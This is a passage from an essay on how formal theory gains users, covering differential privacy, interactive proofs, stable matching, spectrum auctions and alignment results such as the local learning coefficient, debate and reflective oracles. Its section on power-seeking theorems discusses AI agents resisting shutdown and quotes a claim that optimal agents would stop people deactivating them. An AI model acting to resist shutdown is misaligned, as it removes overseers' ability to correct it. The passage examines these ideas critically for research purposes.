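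Some users of the data objected. The demographer Steven Ruggles argued that chance could explain much of the reconstruction's apparent success, and others feared the noise would spoil research on small places. Alabama sued to stop the plan and failed. For the tables that states use to redraw electoral districts, the Bureau chose an ε of 19.61, under a slightly looser version of the definition. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the formula alone guarantees very little at that setting, although the actual protection may be much better.

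Abowd could read the theory and had a say in what the Bureau published. Few people at AI companies can both read formal alignment research and influence what their company does, and no law requires a company to choose a theory of ideal agents.

### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs. A verifier with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover, choosing some of the questions at random, and is very unlikely to accept a false claim. By 1992 theorists had proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which states that any proof can be rewritten so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. The rewriting spreads every error through the whole text. If one round of spot checks catches a false proof at least half the time, twenty rounds will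 miss it less than once in a million.

The same year, Joe Kilian found a way to avoid sending the whole rewritten proof. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the proof, which makes later changes detectable, and then reveals only the parts the verifier asks to see. In 1994, Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages back and forth.

Babai and three colleagues suggested in 1991 that one reliable PC could check the work of unreliable supercomputers. But the check required a special proof, which took far too long to write out for any computation that people cared about. For most of the next two decades, the PCP theorem's main users were other theorists, who used it to show that even approximate solutions to many problems are hard to find.

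Between about 2007 and 2013, researchers found constructions that avoid writing out the long proof. Pinocchio, a system from 2013, produced 288-byte proofs that a computer could check in about 10 milliseconds. Digital currencies then had a use for such proofs, because everyone on the network has to be able to check every payment, and some people wanted to keep their payment details secret. Zcash, launched in 2016, attaches a short proof to each hidden payment showing that it follows the rules. Eli Ben-Sasson, who had spent years finding shorter PCPs, co-wrote the design behind Zcash and later co-founded StarkWare, a company that sells such proof systems.

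### Database theorists examine their field

Papadimitriou (1995) reviewed 25 years of database theory in *Database Metatheory* and considered the relational model its greatest success. Edgar Codd proposed this way of organising data in 1970, and experimental systems at Berkeley and IBM showed in the mid-1970s that it was practical. More than twenty design tools also used the theory of how to divide data among tables. But most products adopted the simplest methods for handling many users at once, and Papadimitriou strongly suspected that theorists had merely justified those choices afterwards.

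The most popular topic, logic databases, had less practical success. These databases can answer recursive questions, such as who all of a person's ancestors are, and the field's main conference accepted 94 papers on them between 1986 and 1992. Papadimitriou was disappointed to find no products that used the methods for such questions, though some of the methods had helped with ordinary ones. A topic's popularity among researchers was evidently a poor predictor of its use outside the field.

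Papadimitriou pictured research as a network that stretches from products to pure theory. In a healthy field, most theorists are a few links away from a practitioner, while in a field in crisis, theorists keep answering their own questions and drift away from the original problem. The average number of links per researcher can be the same in both, so the change may go unnoticed for a long time. The same could happen in formal alignment research, where many theorists might cite a theorem that has no connection to anyone who trains a model.

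Papadimitriou still defended free exploration, but he objected to false claims of usefulness and regretted having made some himself. Most papers on interval graphs, for example, mentioned applications in genetics and cited the 1962 paper that introduced the graphs, but he didn't know whether geneticists had ever used them. He wanted theorists to check such claims as carefully as their proofs, and preferably to run their own experiments. Alex Altair is honest in the way Papadimitriou wanted, because he says openly that his theory of agents doesn't yet make testable predictions, but this also means he can't yet test it with experiments.

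### Secure proofs and insecure systems

Cryptographers, like formal alignment researchers, try to prove that a system will be safe against something clever. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) divide a security proof into a description of the system, a definition of the attacker, some assumptions and the proof itself. Any of these can be wrong, and practitioners can also misread a correct theorem.

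A small difference between a security proof and the real system can hide an attack, as happened with Bluetooth. Two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with two coordinates. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match, which is supposed to expose anyone who has tampered with the points. Yehuda Lindell published a "rigorous proof of security" for this method in 2009. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The six-digit number depended only on the first coordinates, so an attacker could change the second ones to zero without affecting it. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with zero as their secret key. Lindell had treated each point as a single object and assumed that the number was calculated from all of it, so his proof described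 a slightly different system that would have caught the attack.

In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, found a flaw in a paper the system relied on. The paper called for publishing some unnecessary values, which would have let people counterfeit coins. It had been public for more than four years. The company fixed the problem before announcing it.

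Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to keep using proofs. Writing a proof forces people to be precise, the result rules out some kinds of attack, and a step that nobody can prove may point to a real weakness. Attackers also show cryptographers which assumptions were wrong. A theorem about superintelligent agents can't be tested that way until somebody builds such an agent, and by then it may be too late to correct the definitions.

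### The theorems nobody came back for

Gallager's story is encouraging for anyone whose theorem has no readers, but people tell it because it ended well. De Millo and colleagues cite the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and add that most are ignored. Suppose that out of 10,000 theorems neglected for thirty years, 10 turn out to be important. Historians would have 10 success stories to tell, but each neglected theorem would have had only a 0.1% chance of becoming one. Nobody knows the real figure, and a few successes aren't enough to estimate it.

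A theorem can remain an active topic without outside users if enough theorists enjoy working on it. Theorists who enjoyed the PCP theorem taught it to students and applied it to their own problems, and in 2006 Irit Dinur published a much simpler proof. When a practical use finally appeared, many people already understood the ideas.

Formal alignment research has the beginnings of a community like that, with the Alignment Forum, the ILIAD conference and a theory track at MATS. But the big machine-learning conferences have had only 27 agent foundations papers, while a single database conference had 94 on logic databases. The comparison is a little unfair, since agent foundations researchers publish mostly on the forum. Still, when a theory has as few expert readers as infra-Bayesianism, researchers can't count on a stranger to simplify it.

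Formal alignment research may not have decades to wait for a user. Differential privacy took 15 years to reach the US census tables, even though its proof was short and the Census Bureau had a legal duty to protect people's data. The typical MIRI researcher expected human-level AI sooner than that.

Finding readers in a larger field would be quicker than training new ones. Complexity theorists may study a theorem about interactive proofs because it interests them, and work on debate, an alignment method that grew out of that theorem, can find readers among them. A theorem in a formalism used only by its creators has no such existing audience.

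## How economic theory found users

Economists have counted how much theory their journals publish and who cites it. By these counts, theory declined during the same decades that doctors' organisations and telephone companies began hiring theorists to design markets.

### Space and readers

*Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing* (Hamermesh, 2012) sorted 748 articles from three leading general journals by method, using one year from each decade. Pure theory, with no data or simulations, made up 50.7% of the articles in 1963, 57.6% in 1983 and 19.1% in 2011. Most of the lost space went to studies whose authors had assembled their own data. Hamermesh suggests several reasons, including the internet, cheaper computing, and theory becoming so abstruse that editors realised few readers could follow it. An update, *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (Hamermesh, 2025), added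 248 articles from 2024 and found that the decline had stopped.

Card and DellaVigna (2013), in *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics*, reached a different result on theory's share of journal space. In their sample of 13,245 articles from 1970 to 2012, it stayed at about 30%. But they included two more journals, *Econometrica* and the *Review of Economic Studies*, which publish a lot of theory, and they sorted articles by subject instead of method. Theory did worse on citations. After allowing for journal, length and number of authors, theory papers from after 1990 had about 28% fewer citations than earlier ones, relative to a baseline group of fields.

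In the largest of these studies, *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020) trained a program to label about 137,000 articles published between 1970 and 2015 as theoretical, empirical or econometric (about statistical methods). Its labels matched those of human readers about 80% of the time, almost as often as the readers' labels matched each other. At the start of the 1980s, economists cited an empirical paper about half as often as a theoretical one of similar length. The citation rates became equal around 1995. Since about 2000, economists have cited empirical papers more than theoretical ones from the same field, journal and year.

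Empirical papers mostly cite other empirical papers, so as their number grew, citations to empirical work rose automatically. Angrist and colleagues attribute slightly less than half of the rise in the empirical share of citations to this effect. The rest came from economists of every kind, including theorists, citing more empirical work than before.

Outside economics, theory's audience depended on the discipline. By 2015 nearly 70% of the other social sciences' citations to economics went to empirical papers. Computer scientists were the main exception, citing more economics than before and mostly theory, especially game theory and mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result). Galiani, Gálvez and Nachman (2023), in *Specialization Trends in Economics Research*, report flat or falling outside citations for theory in a sample of 24,273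 articles from 1970 to 2016. These findings could both be right if computer scientists took up theory about as fast as other outsiders dropped it. Galiani, Gálvez and Nachman also found that from the 1990s on, theorists concentrated on fewer topics and used more formal proofs and game theory.

More recent figures show a similar pattern. Galofré-Vilà's *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals*, a study of 7,628 articles from 2000 to 2024, found that microeconomics had lost space in four of the five journals. Microeconomics articles also had the fewest citations of ten fields, averaging 114 each, compared with 205 for development economics. Microeconomics is only a stand-in for theory, but about 85% of the microeconomics papers in Angrist and colleagues' data were theoretical.

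Theory therefore lost space in the general journals, mainly between 1983 and 2011, and lost readers among economists. Theorists largely kept writing, however. They started two specialist journals around 1990, and the *Journal of Economic Theory* more than doubled its yearly number of papers between 1980 and 2014. Similarly, theorists in biology kept citing papers full of equations that other biologists passed over. Employers also remained interested in economic theory. Biddle and Hamermesh found that applied microeconomists had partly abandoned theory, yet theorists still earned more than other economists. In agent foundations, by contrast, few people could count on a salary while they waited for readers.

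### Three applicants and three hospitals

The best-known case of economic theory in practical use began with a seven-page article in a mathematics magazine. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, Gale and Shapley (1962) considered how to assign applicants to colleges when both sides have preferences. They called an assignment unstable if an applicant and a college would both prefer each other to what they were assigned, since those two could then make a private deal. They asked whether a stable assignment always exists.

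Their method is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose three hospitals have one job each, and three applicants want them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lakeside | City | Mercy |
| Ben | City | Lakeside | Mercy |
| Cam | Lakeside | Mercy | City |
| City | Cam | Ana | Ben |
| Lakeside | Ben | Cam | Ana |
| Mercy | Ana | Cam | Ben |

Sending Ana to Lakeside, Ben to City and Cam to Mercy gives two applicants their first choice, but the arrangement is unstable. Cam prefers Lakeside to Mercy, and Lakeside prefers Cam to Ana, so Cam and Lakeside could both do better by ignoring their assignments and matching with each other.

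Under Gale and Shapley's procedure, applicants apply to their favourite hospital, and each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicant it has heard from:

1. Ana and Cam apply to Lakeside, and Ben applies to City. Lakeside keeps Cam and rejects Ana. City keeps Ben.
2. Ana applies to City, which prefers her to Ben and rejects him.
3. Ben applies to Lakeside, which prefers him to Cam and rejects Cam.
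4. Cam applies to Mercy, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a job, so the provisional choices become final.

Ana goes to City, Ben to Lakeside and Cam to Mercy. The result has to be stable. If Ana would rather be at Lakeside, she must already have applied there and lost her place to someone Lakeside liked better. Hospitals only replace an applicant with one they prefer, so Lakeside won't want her back. The same argument works for any number of applicants and hospitals, and the procedure always ends because nobody applies to the same hospital twice.

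If hospitals made the offers instead, City would choose Cam, Lakeside would choose Ben and Mercy would choose Ana. Each applicant would have one offer and take it. This assignment is also stable, but it gives Ana and Cam their last choices instead of their second. Gale and Shapley proved that when applicants apply, every applicant does at least as well as in any other stable assignment.

When hospitals make the offers, Ana can also gain by lying. Suppose she claims she would never work at Mercy. Mercy then makes its offer to Cam, who prefers it to City and turns City down. City makes its next offer to Ana, which moves her from her third choice to her second. Alvin Roth, an economist who spent much of his career on such markets, later proved that no applicant can gain by lying when applicants apply to hospitals instead.

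Roth calls Gale and Shapley's 1962 article "short and almost non-technical". They wrote its proofs in ordinary English and joked that a reader "hardly needs to know how to count". They also admitted that they had moved from the real admissions problem to "mathematical make-believe", and said only that some of their ideas might be useful in practice.

### A clearing house older than the theorem

Young American doctors were already using nearly the same procedure. Roth (2002) tells the history in *The Economist as Engineer*. Hospitals had competed for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they were hiring them two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts until a set date. That stopped the early hiring but caused a last-minute scramble, because students held on to one offer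 while waiting for a better one. The profession then set up a central clearing house, modelled on ones in Philadelphia and Boston. Students and hospitals submitted ranked lists, and the clearing house used the lists to match them.

The organisers dropped their first procedure because it gave people bad incentives, and adopted another in 1951. The new procedure filled over 95% of positions into the 1970s. In 1984 Roth showed that it was equivalent to Gale and Shapley's procedure, with the hospitals making the offers.

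The organisers found the matching procedure for doctors by trial and error 11 years before Gale and Shapley published their theorem. The theory explained why the procedure worked and gave people a way to predict what would happen if someone changed it.

That became useful in the mid-1990s, when medical students' organisations began to doubt that the match served their interests and discussed whether to game it or avoid it. The board that ran the match hired Roth in 1995 to design a new procedure and adopted the design in 1997. More than 20,000 doctors a year then got their jobs through it. Pharmacists, dentists and Canadian lawyers soon used it too.

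School systems followed. New York City adopted a version for its high schools in 2003. The year before, it had sent about 30,000 students to schools they hadn't listed. Roth, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Parag Pathak, who all worked on the design, reported that the number fell to about 3,000 in the first year. Boston changed its system in 2005. Roth and Shapley shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics. Internet Scout's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (2012) mentions organ donation as another use of matching theory.

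### What Roth had to add

Roth compares market design to building a suspension bridge. A model with rigid beams and gravity as the only force is elegant, but a builder also has to know about metals, soil and wind. In the medical match, married couples caused much of the trouble. Of more than 20,000 applicants a year, about 1,000 were in couples who wanted two jobs near each other, and this was enough that none of the positive theorems about the simple matching model still held.

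For example, Dan and Eve are a couple who will accept jobs only if Dan works at City and Eve works at Mercy. Fay is single and prefers City to Mercy. City prefers Dan to Fay, and Mercy prefers Fay to Eve. If the couple get their jobs, Mercy will replace Eve with Fay. If Fay is at Mercy, City has a vacancy and she will move there. If Fay is at City, City will replace her with Dan, and Mercy will take Eve. No assignment is stable.

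Theorists could prove that this might happen but not how often. Roth and Elliott Peranson therefore ran possible procedures on the lists that doctors and hospitals had submitted in earlier years. They found stable assignments despite the couples. Letting applicants apply, instead of having hospitals make the offers, changed the outcome for only about one applicant in a thousand, compared with two out of three in the example with Ana, Ben and Cam. Only computation could show that the difference the students had been arguing about, though real, was very small in practice.

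Roth also wanted evidence that stability mattered to real people, and found some in Britain, where several regions had set up clearing houses for doctors with different procedures. The two with stable procedures, in Edinburgh and Cardiff, lasted. Most of those with unstable procedures failed, including Newcastle's, but two small ones survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital. The regions differed in many other ways, so this was weak evidence by itself.

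John Kagel and Roth therefore compared the Edinburgh and Newcastle procedures in a laboratory. Groups of 12 people played firms and workers, and earned $4 to $16 for a match, minus $1 or $2 if they made it early. At first they had no clearing house, and many matched early despite the cost. Then some groups got Edinburgh's procedure and others got Newcastle's, which gave priority to pairs who ranked each other highly. After ten more rounds, people with Edinburgh's procedure had largely stopped matching early, while people with Newcastle's had not. Nothing else differed between the groups, so the procedure must have caused this result.

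Roth also warns theorists who want to be useful that clients want a design quickly, in about a year in the cases he discusses, and that its adoption is partly political. He asks economists to publish the details of their designs, including the untidy ones, so that others can learn from them.

### Selling the airwaves

In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies. It sold many licences at once, in rounds, and the auction stayed open until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. Bidders could watch the prices and switch from one licence to another. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who were advising the telephone company Pacific Bell, had proposed the main idea behind this design.

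*Fortune* magazine called the result "the most dramatic example of the new power of Game Theory". *Auction Theory and Engineering Economic* quotes this line, then examines what theory had actually contributed. The difficulty was much the same as with married doctors, since a licence for one area may be worth more to a company that also has the area next door. Theorists could show that such an auction works well when licences are substitutes for each other. When licences are worth more together, there may be no prices at which supply equals demand.

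The philosopher Francesco Guala argued that no theorem covered the whole design, and that much of it came from laboratory tests and practical adjustments. The historian Edward Nik-Khah went further, arguing that the telephone companies had used the theorists they hired to get rules that suited them. In theory's favor, Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel prize for their work on auction theory, and van Basshuysen (2020) notes that the award also covered its application to the FCC auctions. Guala's account seems closest to the evidence, and it fits what Roth says about the medical match. Theory supplied the auction's basic form and a warning about where it might fail, while people who could test it or bargain over it settled many of the details.

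### Mathiness

In 2015 the economist Paul Romer accused some theorists of "mathiness", his term for using mathematics to hide weak arguments. In good theory, as he described it, each symbol is tied to a word and each word to something people can measure. In mathiness the symbols look just as rigorous, but these ties are loose, so an author can prove one thing and claim another. For example, he criticised a 2010 growth model for including an input called "location" without making clear how anyone would measure it.

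Romer expected mathiness to hurt honest theorists as well. Readers can't tell it from real theory without working through the paper. If they are disappointed too often, they will stop taking any paper with symbols seriously, and theorists will then have less reason to do careful work. The argument resembles George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay the full price for a good one.

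Dani Rodrik's defence of mathematics in *Economics Rules*, published the same year, works as a reply to Romer. Rodrik argues that economists need mathematics because they aren't clever enough to do without it. It makes them state their assumptions and check that their conclusions follow, whereas in prose they could shift between meanings of a word without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to keep using mathematics, but it doesn't fully answer Romer, since a valid proof can still be about the wrong thing.

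Readers can be disappointed even if nobody has hidden anything, as David Matolcsi was when he found how few results infra-Bayesianism had. A reader who has been disappointed once may well skip the next formal post, even if it's by someone else. Gale and Shapley avoided the problem by saying plainly how far they had moved from real college admissions.

### The missing client

Roth had a client with the authority to adopt his design. The match ran every year, so its organisers could see whether a change had helped. People who didn't know the theory could also see the failures, because students were taking jobs two years early and couples were leaving the match. The FCC was also a client, and it had licences to sell and would hold more auctions.

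Formal alignment research mostly has none of this. No company has asked for a theory of ideal agents, and MIRI's funders paid for research without needing an answer by a certain date. AI companies repeatedly decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and their models fail in ways that people can see. But a theorem about an agent whose world is too complex for it to model doesn't yet help a company decide which model to hold back.

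Theorists can't fix all of this by looking harder for clients. The medical profession could experiment. It discarded its first procedure and kept the second, and Edinburgh replaced an unstable 1967 scheme with a stable one in 1969. People might not get a second try with a superintelligent AI, so theorists can't wait for a failure to attract a client.

The inputs were also easier to obtain in economics. A doctor can write down a ranked list of hospitals, and a couple of phone calls can establish whether an assignment is unstable. Nobody can write down what people want from a superintelligent AI as a ranked list, or check as easily whether a definition of an agent fits a real system.

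Matching and auctions are also among economists' greatest successes, so they are not typical of economic theory. Angrist and colleagues counted nearly 55,000 theoretical papers, and most of the economists who wrote them never had a client like Roth's.

Still, alignment theorists could start as Roth did, with a procedure that people already used but didn't fully understand. The forum post "RL with KL penalties" did something similar for a common way to fine-tune language models, so its readers had a reason to care before they reached the equations.

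## Formal alignment results that gained an audience

A few formal results about alignment found readers beyond the people who proved them. Researchers now use singular learning theory to measure trained networks, and people who argue that AI is dangerous cite theorems about power-seeking. Debate, a proposal that began as an analogy with complexity theory, has attracted both experimenters and theorists. About ten years passed before a team at Google needed reflective oracles.

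### A measurement from singular learning theory

A simple way to judge the complexity of a statistical model is to count its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This works badly for neural networks, because a network can often behave exactly the same way with many different parameter settings. Statisticians call such models singular. In the 2000s Sumio Watanabe worked out how to measure their complexity, using difficult algebraic geometry, and other researchers used his results to choose between statistical models.

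*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's measure to a single trained network. Two of the five authors were at Timaeus, an alignment research organisation, and the other three at universities in Melbourne.

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how freely a trained network's parameters can change without much increase in its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If λ is low, many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the network is effectively simpler than its parameter count suggests.

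Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two loss functions that have two parameters each, so counting parameters would give both the same complexity. The first, w₁² + w₂², is a round bowl with λ = 1. The second, w₁²w₂⁴, is flat along both axes and has λ = 1/4. Cutting ε to a sixteenth of its value also cuts the volume of acceptable settings to a sixteenth in the first case, but only to a half in the second.

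Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ another way. They let the parameters wander at random near the trained settings, with a pull towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. With n training examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained settings).

With 50,000 examples, for instance, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 46. The paper includes pseudocode and a guide to running the method, so an engineer can use it without learning the algebraic geometry.

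*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tests whether this shortcut gives the right answer for large networks. It uses deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. Theorists already knew the true coefficients for these networks, and the estimates matched them in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on a standard set of small pictures, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum used in training. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images. These differences couldn't be seen in the training loss, which fell to about zero in most runs. The coefficients for this network are less certain than those for linear networks because their true values aren't known and so can't be used to check them.

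Mathematicians have since done more work on the exact values. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound that covers many three-layer networks, and cites both the new estimator and the older theory. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also taken up the coefficient. In *Learning Theory*, a page of its research agenda, the institute asks whether the coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty during training. If it could, developers might be able to intervene before a model became dangerous. But that is still a research question, and so far the coefficient has mainly helped people study training.

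### Most goals and the off switch

Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Critics replied that they were treating machines too much like people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studied the question in Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, an agent moves between states and a reward function gives it points for each state it visits.

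Suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and settle in either the library or the garage. It can't change its mind later, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. One of the three end states is worth 3 points, another 2 and another 1. There are six ways to assign these points:

| Off | Library | Garage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
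| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because two of the three end states require it. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with certain symmetries. Among all the ways of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the action that keeps more end states available as favour the alternative. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

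Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the reward an agent can expect from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose a robot can either switch off or stay on and choose between two rooms, and each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The robot can expect 1/2 if it switches off and 2/3 if it stays on and picks the better room, so staying on counts as seeking power. They also consider the video game Pac-Man without its usual score. Most reward functions still favour not running straight into a ghost, because death leads to a single final screen while survival keeps thousands of other outcomes available.

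Turner and colleagues' paper, published at NeurIPS in 2021, gave people who worried about AI a theorem to cite. It became prominent enough for philosophers to examine closely. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that such theorems don't establish what is needed to make the case that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

The theorem is easy to overstate. If the robot had 999 rooms to choose from instead of two, staying on would be best in 99.9% of the assignments. That figure counts rearrangements of the rewards, and developers don't choose among those at random, so it isn't the probability that a real AI would resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that the results apply only to agents that act optimally in finite environments. They also include an environment where gaining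 power is a detour for most reward functions. Still, they gave some encouragement to readers who overstated the result, because they expected the main conclusions to generalise and wrote that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found similar tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. This answers the objection to assuming optimality, but the result still counts possible parameter settings without showing which ones training is likely to produce.

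Turner later criticized the original approach. Another researcher had argued early on that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that the goals an agent learns can differ greatly from its reward function. Turner disagreed at the time, but later called that disagreement a serious error that had made the work far less useful. Turner also added a warning to an explanation of the theorems that readers should not think of a reward function as specifying the trained system's goal. On this view, reward shapes the system during training but needn't become its goal. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal measure of value.

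An AI might well resist shutdown for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave. The theorem makes those reasons more precise, but it doesn't establish how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown, which most people citing it would like to know.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which won.

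Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation that the judge has no time to repeat. One debater states what the result was halfway through. If the other disagrees, they repeat the process on the first half; otherwise, they repeat it on the second. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If one debater has been truthful throughout, the other will be wrong about that step.

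The paper generalises this by comparing the judge to an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If a system proposes an answer with supporting evidence and the judge checks it, the class becomes NP. If two systems debate for a polynomial number of rounds and play perfectly, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving, Christiano and Amodei warn that these arguments are "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

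They also ran debate experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an early follow-up in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier. It also examines when telling the truth is the best way to win, which the analogy leaves open.

Theoretical work on debate has also continued. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats each human judgement as a query and looks for forms of debate that need few queries. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with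 a million gates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) builds on the same framework.

Complexity theorists have their own reasons to read this work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that proving certain problems need slightly more than log n bits would also give new lower bounds on circuit size, which are notoriously hard to prove. Debate was also a new problem of a kind some of them already knew. Mario Szegedy, one of Brown-Cohen's co-authors, had worked with Babai on the 1991 proposal for checking supercomputers.

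A large gap still separates these theorems from a trained model. UK AISI points out that a proof about perfect play helps only if training gets close enough to it. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate also allow a small fraction of failures. If that fraction were 0.1%, a system that answered a million questions could give 1,000 bad answers, and one might be enough to cause serious harm.

### Reflective oracles

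Two players in a repeated game can try to learn each other's strategies. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players will end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, if each starts out giving some probability to the other's actual strategy. They called this condition a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on predictions about the other. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's guesses can include the strategy the other actually uses. If they also consider copying the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that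 neither had considered.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed a far larger set of strategies that works, containing every strategy a computer program can follow and the relevant best responses. They relied on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs, including ones that consult the same device. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 more than half the time.

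A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking the oracle about its own output and then doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case where the rules allow either answer. No computer can implement such an oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one ever more closely, although it cannot compute how close it is at any point.

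Reflective oracles answered a problem that game theorists had known about for more than twenty years, but few people built on them. Demski and Garrabrant explained them in plain language in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and noted several major limitations. As late as May 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* described a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as "perhaps underappreciated". The main limitation of that version is that it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power. In July, Cole Wyeth published a forum post that used reflective oracles. The forum's *embedded agency* page lists the post with 36 points and no comments.

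According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), the 2016 paper also did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two of the three original authors worked on the new paper. In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth advised newcomers to read the new paper instead of the earlier work.

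In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google, developed a theory of AI agents that learn alongside other learning agents. Each agent has to predict others that are predicting it, so the theory needed a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent gives some probability to how the others actually behave. They called reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction" and used them to define ideal agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. It therefore cooperates, whereas standard game theory recommends defecting.

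One of the Google researchers later explained that the team had been studying multi-agent learning and had come to reflective oracles while looking for suitable tools. They did most of the work before Wyeth's paper appeared and reached some similar results independently. (The groups weren't entirely separate, since Marcus Hutter's name is on both papers.)

A few months later, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026), also from Google, reported experiments with a learning method inspired by the theory. Agents played 100-round games of prisoner's dilemma, half against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent with randomly chosen habits. They had to work out which kind they were facing from the other player's moves, and they learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the simple opponents, or told the agents which kind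 they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

In Weis and colleagues' explanation, an agent that meets varied opponents learns to adapt during a game. An opponent can exploit such an agent by making cooperation the agent's best response while cooperating less itself. When two agents try to exploit each other this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The experiments are only weak evidence that reflective oracles are useful. The theory helped inspire the experiments, but a standard learning method that didn't come from the theory also learned to cooperate, so an engineer could have got cooperative agents without it.

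*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a fellowship project that Wyeth helped supervise, addresses a problem much like the one that motivated infra-Bayesianism. In one example, every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the rest may be unpredictable. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, in its ordinary form, can fail to learn even this pattern. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle learns it and many other patterns that fix only part of a sequence. The result covers prediction but not decisions, so it doesn't replace Kosoy and Appel's theory, but it suggests that some of what they wanted is possible within a more familiar framework.

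### Testing the explanations

The four cases suggest several possible reasons why a formal result spreads:

| Result | Gives people a number to compute | Fits in a sentence | Authors ran experiments on it | Academic field already interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Yes | Not easily | Yes | Bayesian statistics |
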